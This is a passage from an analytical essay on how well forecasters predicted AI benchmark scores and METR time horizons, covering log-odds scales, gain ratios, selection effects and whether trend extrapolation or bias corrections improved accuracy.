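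Steinhardt's own forecasts show that the direction of an error can depend on the horizon. In July 2022 he slightly overestimated the MATH score a year ahead. *AI forecasting two years in* mentions that at about the same time he gave a median of 80.7% for 2024. If he meant the end of that year, he was 14 points too low by Metaculus's figure. The forecasters in Metaculus's AI tournament showed the opposite pattern, underestimating benchmark scores a few months ahead but not those almost two years ahead, so no standard correction for horizon would suit both sets of forecasts.

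### Ten points near the ceiling

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, and the last few points are usually the hardest. A system that goes from 40% to 50% has eliminated a sixth of its failures. One that goes from 85% to 95% has eliminated two-thirds of them. Log-odds allow for this by comparing successes with failures. For a score p, written as a fraction:

Log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

On the log-odds scale, going from 40% to 50% is a gain of 0.41, and going from 85% to 95% is a gain of 1.21, about three times as much.

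Measuring errors in log-odds instead of percentage points changes how some of them compare. In AI Digest's survey, the median forecast was 12.6 points too low on OSWorld and 7.1 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. In log-odds, the two errors are almost the same size (−0.57 and +0.55) because the SWE-bench scores were closer to 100%.

The choice of scale matters more for MATH. Hypermind's first forecast was 37.6 points too low. The tournament experts' forecast was 14.8 points too low, using Metaculus's figure for the result, so the error was about 60% smaller. In log-odds, the error fell only from 1.94 to 1.52, or about 20%. If the tournament's result was actually 87%, the experts' error was about 0.5 in log-odds, and the improvement was large on both scales.

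Log-odds aren't always the right scale. Using them assumes that a score of 100% is attainable, which may not be true if a benchmark has faulty problems. Near 100%, they can also make an error of one or two percentage points look large. A conclusion is safer if it holds on both scales.

### How many separate tests are there?

AI Digest asked about five benchmarks, but a single new model can raise the scores on several of them. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored well above earlier models on both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate strongly with scores on the other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five reflect the same general ability.

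If n forecasts have equally variable errors, and every pair of errors has correlation r, their average is as informative as this many independent forecasts:

Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent tests is 12 ÷ 6.5, or about 1.8. Adding more benchmarks hardly helps, because the number can never exceed two at that correlation. At a correlation of 0.2, the 12 benchmarks are equivalent to almost four independent tests.

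Nobody has measured how correlated the errors in these forecasts are. Correlated scores don't guarantee correlated errors, since forecasters may foresee the general advance and be wrong only about particular tests. In AI Digest's survey, some forecasts were too high and others too low, which suggests that this happened to some extent. But if progress in 2025 had been much faster than anyone expected, all five forecasts would probably have been too low. We would therefore learn more from another year of forecasts than from another five benchmarks.

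### Different people under the same name

Hypermind, AI Digest and LEAP drew on very different groups, and the label "superforecaster" can refer to different people. *AI forecasting two years in* ranks "Hypermind superforecasters" last, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* repeats the term when it concludes that superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament and in LEAP are a much more select group, so Hypermind's poor results are weak evidence about them. According to Murphy and colleagues, most of those on LEAP finished in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament in at least one year, and the others did very well on a public forecasting site.

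Small groups make this problem worse. The tournament's AI experts gave a median 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of human-level AI by 2030, but only five of them answered. A wider group of 12 to 15 experts from all fields gave 3%.

Hadshar reports an even larger difference on economic growth. Five AI experts in the tournament gave a median chance of 25% that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The organizers asked the same question in a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, and the median among the 23 AI experts who answered was 5%. The follow-up offered no reward for accuracy and involved no group discussion, which may explain part of the drop. ChatGPT's release during the survey is unlikely to have lowered anyone's forecast of AI-driven growth. An analyst who treated the two medians as earlier and later forecasts from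 "AI experts" would see a large change of opinion that may not have occurred.

The later forecasts also differ from one another. AI Digest's and LEAP's forecasts for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 were nine points apart, which is about as large as the differences between periods that we are trying to measure.

### Tests and rules that change

OSWorld's developers revised most of its tasks midway through the forecast period, and Epoch AI notes that they later changed another 10% of the instructions. Because of such changes, a respondent could have correctly predicted how good AI would become and still been wrong about its OSWorld score.

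Whether a forecast was too high or too low can also depend on which results count. In August 2023, researchers reported a MATH score of 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own code. A reader of *AI forecasting two years in* asked why this shouldn't count, since nothing in the text of Steinhardt's Metaculus question seemed to rule it out. Another commenter replied that the questions assumed no calculators, and that an early-2022 comment on a similar question had specified this. The commenter argued that many contest problems become easy when a program can try a thousand possible answers. The record without such tools was 69.6% in June. If that record still stood in late August, a forecast of 80% for that month would have been about 10 points too high if such tools were excluded and about 4 points too low if they were allowed.

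Hypermind's software limited how wide forecasters could make their intervals, and AI Digest's respondents didn't face that limit. This difference could explain why AI Digest's intervals contained the actual result more often, even if people had not become less overconfident.

### Why early results look like underpredictions

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster predicts when AI will reach 100 independent milestones, and gives each a median date ten years away. If the yearly chance of reaching each remaining milestone is constant, it must be about 6.7% to give a 50% chance over ten years.

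After three years, AI will have reached about 19 of the milestones. If researchers score only those 19, they will find that every forecast was too late, by an average of more than eight years. The results will omit the other 81 milestones because AI hasn't reached them yet. After ten years, AI will have reached about 50, and every scored forecast will still be too late. Forecasts that were too early will appear in the results only after that. After 20 years, AI will have reached about 75 milestones, 50 of them before the median date and 25 after it.

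The forecaster never made a systematic error. To see this, researchers would need to check the probability she gave of arrival within three years for all 100 milestones. She gave each about 19%, and about 19 arrived. If 35 had arrived, that would be good evidence of underprediction, because luck alone would typically move the count by only about four.

The superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% on the Olympiad question can be scored, since each is a probability for a set date. But researchers included the question among the 38 they scored in 2025 only because AI had won gold by then. Forecasters in the tournament also estimated when a single AI system would meet four conditions, including passing a two-hour Turing test and quickly learning the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. That question was still open in 2025, so forecasters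 got no credit for thinking such a system was years away.

Without the Olympiad question, the average probability that superforecasters gave to the AI outcomes rises from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' average rises from 24.6% to 30%. Both are still well below the 50% that a calibrated group would average. The three benchmark questions had fixed dates, so early resolution doesn't explain the underprediction on them.

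It matters more for the surveys of researchers. In the 2023 survey, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was 27 years away. If the chance was the same each year, that median implies about a 7% chance of a solution within three years. The survey had 39 tasks, so even well-calibrated respondents would see a few of the distant ones arrive very early. To judge the survey as a whole, researchers would have to count how many of the 39 tasks AI could do by a fixed date and compare that count with the number the respondents' probabilities implied.

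People can also choose examples because they were surprising. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites the jump on FrontierMath in late 2024 as part of a pattern of experts underestimating AI. That jump is evidence of a forecasting error only if someone had recorded a forecast, as some of AI Digest's respondents had.

### Measuring the forecast against the progress

A miss of ten points is serious if AI improved by 12 points and fairly small if it improved by 60. The gain ratio adjusts for this:

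Gain ratio = (forecast − starting score) ÷ (result − starting score)

A ratio below 1 means the forecast was too low. The last column of the table uses the same formula, but with starting scores, forecasts and results converted to log-odds.

| Forecasters and benchmark | Made | Horizon | Start | Forecast | Result | Gain ratio | Ratio in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, MATH | Aug 2021 | 10 months | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 0.13 | 0.26 |
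| Hypermind, MMLU | July 2022 | 11 months | 67.5% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 2022 tournament experts, MATH | Oct 2022 | up to 26 months | 50.3% | 80% | 94.8% | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| AI Digest, FrontierMath | Dec 2024–Jan 2025 | about 1 year | 2.0% (before o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| AI Digest, RE-Bench | Dec 2024–Jan 2025 | about 1 year | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 | – |
| AI Digest, OSWorld | Dec 2024–Jan 2025 | about 1 year | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
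| AI Digest, Cybench | Dec 2024–Jan 2025 | about 1 year | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| AI Digest, SWE-bench Verified | Dec 2024–Jan 2025 | about 1 year | 71.7% (after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 1.77 | 2.07 |
| LEAP experts, FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | about 5 months | 19% | 31% | 40.7% | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| LEAP experts, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Nov–Dec 2025 | about 1 year, still open | 6.7% | 14% | at least 33% | at most 0.28 | at most 0.42 |
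| LEAP experts, METR 80% time horizon | Apr–May 2026 | about 8 months, still open | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | at least 3.1 hours | at most 1.19 | – |

The 2022 tournament's other two benchmarks, MMLU and QuALITY, aren't in the table because the institute's summary gives probabilities for them instead of medians. Both groups gave the results less than a 50% chance, so their ratios were below 1.

The ratios in the last two rows can only fall, because the records can still rise before the end of 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, using Todd's 53% instead of the Forecasting Research Institute's 33% would lower the ratio to 0.16. For time horizons, the ratio of 1.19 uses the May measurement that the Forecasting Research Institute reported. That ratio will fall to 0.42 if AI reaches six hours by the end of the year.

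The ratio can depend as much on the starting score as on the forecast. For SWE-bench Verified, the table starts from o3's score, which AI Digest later excluded. The ratio is 1.38 when starting from the best eligible score, 62%, and 1.27 when starting from the 55% that the survey first listed. All three ratios show overprediction, but by very different amounts.

In other cases the starting figure can change the conclusion. LEAP's forecast of AI-assisted work has a ratio of 1.25 when the forecast is measured from the 2% that panelists had seen and the result from the revised 4.1%. The ratio is 0.54 if both are measured from 2%, and slightly below zero if both are measured from 4.1%, as though panelists had expected a decline.

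Pooling forecasts can also hide opposite errors. The FrontierMath ratio of 0.98 combines forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced o3. The ratio was 0.23 for people who answered before the announcement, when the starting score was 2%, and 1.6 for those who answered afterward, when it was 24%.

The geometric mean is the best way to average the ratios because it makes expecting half the actual progress and expecting twice the actual progress cancel out. The five AI Digest ratios then average 0.93, or about 0.87 with the lower starting score for SWE-bench Verified. Hypermind's two ratios, at almost the same horizon, were 0.13 and 0.26, so the later AI Digest forecasts look much more accurate.

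Much of the apparent improvement comes from comparing different people. In July 2022, Steinhardt and the Metaculus community forecast MATH and MMLU about a year ahead and came close on both. Comparing them with AI Digest's respondents would show little improvement. The most comparable groups are probably the 2022 tournament's experts and LEAP's, since the same institute recruited both and rewarded both for accuracy. The 2022 experts' ratio was 0.67 on MATH and the LEAP experts' was 0.55 on FrontierMath, so by this measure the later experts did slightly worse, even at a much shorter horizon. In log-odds the ratios were 0.48 and 0.61, so the later experts did slightly better. One benchmark from each period can't settle the matter, but these results don't show the large improvement that Hypermind's figures suggest.

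Hypermind's ratios also leave out its two vision benchmarks, where its forecasts were close. Its first round covered four benchmarks ten months ahead, and AI Digest's survey included four benchmarks with percentage scores about a year ahead. The mean absolute error was 13.5 points for Hypermind and 10.1 for AI Digest, or 0.67 and 0.54 in log-odds. Without the largest miss from each set, Hypermind's error was smaller, at 5.5 points compared with 6.8 for AI Digest. The later forecasts had no miss as large as the one on MATH in 2022, but they were no more accurate on the other benchmarks.

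### One publication's yearly predictions

Some of these problems disappear if the same publication makes predictions every year with the same horizon. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. The following edition grades each as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. The table counts a partial hit as half a hit.

| Editions | Graded predictions | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Hit rate | Full hits only |
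|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | 39 | 21 | 4 | 14 | 59% | 54% |
| 2023–2025 | 30 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 55% | 40% |

The hit rate fell by four points between the two periods. With so few predictions, luck alone would give that difference a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the fall is not evidence of a real change. The rate for full hits fell by 14 points, only a little more than one standard deviation. Much of that fall comes from the 2025 edition, which had two full hits and five partial ones.

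State of AI Report's authors grade their own predictions, and some grades are generous. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists all 69 grades with reasons. In 2021 the authors predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best score, 90.88%, with a tenth as many parameters. They counted this as a hit, although the model they cite missed both conditions, scoring 89.53% with about a fifth as many parameters. They also counted their 2020 prediction of the first model with 10 trillion parameters as a hit, because Microsoft had demonstrated a way to train models that large.

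Later editions have similar cases. The authors predicted in 2023 that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of a major US chart or Spotify's top hits of 2024. They scored this as correct, citing a song that had appeared before the prediction and another that reached number 27 in Germany. They also say that they never edit a prediction after publication, but according to their scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened a prediction that a large AI company would acquire a chip maker so that building one would also count. They scored that prediction as correct too. A prediction that regulators would investigate a media company for misusing AI in the 2024 election got half credit with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time."

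If we downgraded those four hits to partial hits and the investigation to a miss, the rates would be 56% for the earlier editions and 50% for the later ones. Changing five disputed grades would therefore shift the results by about as much as the two periods differ.

Boldness is harder to adjust for. A 2018 prediction that deep learning would continue to dominate the discussion was fairly safe. A 2025 prediction that President Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws, and that the Supreme Court would then strike down the order, was bolder. The authors say they prefer to predict unlikely events, because predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing". If their predictions have become bolder, a stable hit rate could mean they have become better at forecasting. They don't give probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check whether the predictions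 they were most confident about came true more often.

The form of the predictions also creates a bias opposite to the one for distant milestones. Most of them state that something will happen within a year, so almost every miss looks like an overprediction. The 2023 edition, for instance, predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, which happened later than predicted. A rare miss in the other direction was the 2024 prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, when it more than doubled to $3 billion. The series also has no way to record important developments that it didn't predict. For example, none of the nine predictions in the 2022 edition was that a chatbot would reach a mass audience.

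Many of the predictions also concern business and politics more than AI's abilities. Some are about the market value of ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, or mergers among chip startups. In the editions from 2018 to 2024, the authors' hit rate was 38% on investment, 44% on hardware and 63% on research. Among the research predictions, the rate was 67% for the 12 from 2018 to 2022 and 58% for the six from 2023 to 2025. Changing one of those six from a miss to a hit would raise the later rate to 75%.

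## Did new forecasting methods reduce the error?

After the misses of 2021 and 2022, many forecasters changed their methods. They began to extend measured trends instead of judging how hard a test looked. Some moved to logarithmic scales, merged many benchmarks into one index, or raised their forecasts to correct for earlier underestimates.

Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which some forecasters are told to follow a trend and others to use their own judgment, which would show whether these changes helped. Researchers have run a few backtests, in which they hide the latest results from a formula and check how well it would have predicted them. These suggest that a trend in a combined index predicts scores a few months ahead better than a trend in a single benchmark does, but they don't compare the formulas with human forecasters.

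### Extending the trend

To extend a trend, a forecaster lists the record scores and their dates, fits a line through them, and reads off its value at the target date. The forecaster still has to judge which results to include and how far back to go. On the MATH benchmark in 2022, moving the starting point by a day greatly changed the forecast.

The written explanations in AI Digest's survey weakly support extrapolating past trends, since some respondents whose Cybench forecasts were inaccurate hadn't used that method. On RE-Bench, Epoch AI found that respondents who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 relied somewhat more on past rates of improvement than the others did, and the result was 1.13. Some of those who forecast below 0.9 described their answers as naive guesses. On revenue, though, following the trend produced forecasts that were too low. Many respondents assumed growth of two or three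 times a year, and revenue grew 4.8 times.

In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues) used a formula to extend benchmark trends to January 2026. The survey's respondents had forecast scores for the end of 2025 a month or two earlier, and three of the benchmarks happened to be the same.

| Benchmark | Trend formula | Survey median | Result |
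|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the first two benchmarks, the formula missed by 11 points on average and the survey by 13.6. The formula did much worse on RE-Bench, where it used scores from only eight models. METR had tested those models without much effort to get their best performance, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that the forecast might be too low. The formula included no knowledge of hacking or programming, yet it was about as accurate as the survey on two of the three benchmarks, though three are too few to show whether people or formulas forecast better.

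The formula also predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would reach 90% around March 2026. Anthropic announced a model with 93.9% in April.

The forecast depended heavily on the choice of data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with a simple set of tools and 62.2% with the best public setup. When Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated only the results from their simple setup, their forecast for January 2026 was 54% instead of 87%.

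### Choosing a scale

METR's time horizons grow by multiplication, so forecasters plot them on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line:

ln(horizon) = a + b × time

The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ b. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), argues that this simple line was appropriate because there were only 12 frontier models to fit, and a curve with more parameters would probably have fit noise in the data. It also acknowledges that the start of an S-curve looks almost the same as exponential growth, so the data couldn't show when growth would level off.

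Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that its turning point had passed in June 2025. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at the turning point, so theirs implied that horizons would never exceed twice their June 2025 level. It fitted the known data far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But their curve had an extra parameter, and they fitted it to minimize this error, which METR's method doesn't do. They meant the curve as a warning that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a forecast of their own.

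The next results favored the exponential over the curve that had fit the earlier data better. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compared Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with the faster trend since 2024. The model's horizon was slightly above the trend at 50% reliability, and on it or slightly below at 80%.

Equal steps on METR's scale of task length aren't equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who projected the pace of progress below 30 minutes onto longer tasks would have forecast too much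 progress. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line on this scale, so the problem matters less for forecasts made now.

Benchmark scores need a different scale because they stop at 100%. Todd says one of his two main mistakes was not fully appreciating how scores move along a curve with such a limit. At the low end, a model that doubles its score from 2% to 4% has made about as much progress as one that doubles it from 10% to 20%, and much more than one that gains the same two points from 10%. Log-odds give nearly the same result, since the increase in log-odds from 2% to 4% would raise a score of 10% to 18.5%. They also work at high scores, where doubling doesn't, because 60% can't become 120%.

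FrontierMath shows how much the choice of scale can matter. The best score rose from 2% in November 2024 to 19% in the summer of 2025. Extending that trend five months to the end of the year gives about 29% if the rise is linear in percentage points and about 50% if it is linear in log-odds. The actual score was 40.7%, so the first forecast would have been about 12 points too low and the second about 9 points too high. Todd's correction was in the right direction here, but applying it in full would have overshot.

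Thinking in S-curves also misled the people who expected SWE-bench Verified scores to climb quickly from 72%. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100% is steepest at 50%, so at 72% it's already flattening. Pimpale and colleagues' backtest can't show whether S-curves help overall, because all six methods it tested used one.

### Combining benchmarks into one index

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long trend because most models score near zero on it at first and near the ceiling a year or two later. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale by assuming that every score follows the same formula:

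Score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the score is 50%. If α is 2, the score is 73% when C is half a unit above D and 88% when C is a whole unit above D. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all 1,324 known scores. A forecaster can then extend the trend in the best models' capability, which had been rising by about 0.55 units a year, and use the formula to convert the projected capability into a score on any one benchmark.

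The best evidence for this approach comes from Pimpale and colleagues, who backtested a similar index. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for frontier models across six benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Method | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
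|---|---|---|
| Predict the benchmark directly | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Predict users' ratings of chatbots, then the benchmark | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Predict a combined index, then the benchmark | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using the index as an intermediate step cut the error of forecasts from release dates by about a third. Using chatbot ratings instead also improved forecasts from release dates, but it made forecasts from compute much worse. The tests covered few frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence of how the methods would do over longer periods.

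An index can also produce forecasts that are too low on the questions forecasters are usually asked. Ho and colleagues think the index probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because almost every model so far has scored near zero on them. The formula also predicts a model's score from its overall capability, while most forecasting questions are about the highest score any model will get. A model that is especially good at the kind of task being tested often sets that record. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability implied.

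### When progress changes speed

All these methods assume that progress will continue at its recent pace. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, extrapolation can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

Ho and colleagues tested their index at a difficult time for forecasting, September 2024, when OpenAI had just released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They found that a trend drawn then would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. The underestimate may have been larger than that. From June 2024 to August 2025, the best model's capability rose by 0.84 units, compared with the 0.40 it would have risen at the pace before April 2024, when the index began to rise faster. A trend drawn in September would have been somewhat steeper than the earlier pace because it included a few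 months of faster progress, but it could still have missed a large part of the year's gain.

Forecasters could try to spot such a change early and switch to the new trend. In simulations with a moderate amount of noise, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that didn't contain one, so forecasters who switched trends every time it reported one would often overestimate progress.

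Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted results up to six months ahead. On three of four measures of progress, two straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. On the fourth, a machine-learning test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, a single line did best. The two-line method benefits from hindsight because Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models had improved faster. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 could not have drawn the second line because there were no reasoning models to fit it to.

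Todd also misjudged this change of pace. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and he often forecast values halfway between the old trend and the new one. Epoch AI later estimated that growth in its index had sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons by 40% that October. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and Todd says he also gave too little weight to the chance that it would speed up again.

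Choosing a forecast between the two trends was reasonable when he did it. Over the 21 months from March 2025 to the end of 2026, time horizons would grow 8-fold if they doubled every seven months and 38-fold if they doubled every four. A forecast halfway between on a log scale, about 17-fold, would be wrong by a factor of 2.2 whichever trend continued, while picking the wrong trend would produce an error of almost a factor of five.

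Todd writes that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterward. This is the most direct claim anyone has made that a change of method helped, but there is little to check it against except his forecast of a six-hour time horizon, which isn't due until the end of this month.

At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project forecasters' median estimate was that AI time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. By April, Kokotajlo had revised this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. In two years, horizons would grow 21-fold at the old rate, 40-fold at Lifland's and 64-fold at Kokotajlo's. Starting from five hours, AI would need 28 months at the old rate, or 20 at Kokotajlo's, to reach tasks that take a person a working month.

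Part of the revision came from new models that stayed on the faster trend, and part came from a change to the test. In January 2026 METR added and removed tasks and measured the models again. METR (2026) reports that the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (5.4 months to 4.3). That drop is about the size of Lifland's whole revision. A forecaster who had extended the old trend correctly could therefore still have needed to change the forecast because the test changed.

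By August, Lifland and colleagues thought time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a way to predict when AI could replace programmers, partly because nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to do so. They added a method based on uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that uplift would be 20 when AI could replace programmers. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which is closer to what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the date would be November 2027.

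Lifland and colleagues also tried extrapolating revenue, and found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement between methods would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the inputs. Even with the extra methods, the forecasters didn't anticipate the acceleration that METR reported in November.

Extrapolation can also overestimate progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that time horizons grow in proportion to computing power. Using OpenAI's projection of its computing power, they calculate that AI would handle month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than simple extrapolation of the trend would predict. Their model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development through better software alone, so it is a poor guide if METR is right about Anthropic.

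A forecast based on the combined index can soon be tested. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI extended the trend for reasoning models, which had been rising by 14 points a year, to 169.9 at the end of December. The 90% interval for a new record-setting model is 166.2 to 176.3. The record in the data was 162.5, from June. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index's method changed on 4 November, so someone will have to recalculate the new models' scores by the old method before scoring the forecast.

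### Raising forecasts to offset past errors

Someone who has been too low before can simply aim higher. The easiest way is to multiply the expected gain by a fixed factor k:

Corrected forecast = starting score + k × (forecast − starting score)

Few forecasters say how much they adjust their numbers, so there's no record of forecasts before and after such a correction. But its effect can be estimated for the four benchmarks in AI Digest's survey that are scored as percentages. The table gives the signed errors in percentage points. As with the earlier gain ratios, the starting score for SWE-bench Verified is from after OpenAI announced o3 (71.7%), and the starting score for FrontierMath is from before the announcement (2%).

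| Benchmark | Original forecast | Gain × 1.2 | Gain × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | +7.1 | +10.4 | +15.3 |
| Cybench | −20.0 | −14.6 | −6.5 |
| OSWorld | −12.6 | −5.5 | +5.2 |
| FrontierMath | −0.7 | +6.9 | +18.3 |
| Mean absolute error | 10.1 | 9.3 | 11.3 |

Multiplying the forecast gains by 1.2 would have reduced the average error by less than a point, and multiplying them by 1.5 would have increased it. The correction would have reduced the error on Cybench and OSWorld but increased it on the other two benchmarks, where the forecasts were already high enough.

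Even the small improvement relies on hindsight, because the factor of 1.2 was chosen after the results were known. A forecaster in late 2024 would have had to derive a factor from earlier forecasting errors. The 2022 tournament experts' gain ratio of 0.67 on MATH implies a factor of 1.5, which increased the error here. Hypermind's ratio of 0.26 on MMLU implies a factor of almost 4, which would have raised the Cybench forecast to about 139%.

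The outcome also depends on the starting scores. If SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath both start from their scores after o3, the average error falls to 8.2 points with a factor of 1.2 and to 8.6 with a factor of 1.5. If both start from their scores before o3, it rises to 10.2 and 12.3 points respectively, even after capping a SWE-bench forecast of 104.5% at 100%.

The larger correction, multiplying the expected gain on FrontierMath by 1.5, would have cut the error of LEAP's experts from 9.7 points to 3.7. Both groups were forecasting the same benchmark for the same date, but only LEAP's experts had been too cautious, and neither group could have known in advance whether it was.

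The AI Futures Project has corrected its forecasts in the opposite direction. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues slowed the timeline of *AI 2027* to 65% of its original pace, which put the arrival of AI that can replace a company's programmers in 2028. At 90% of the original pace, the top of the range they gave in August, that AI would arrive about ten months earlier.
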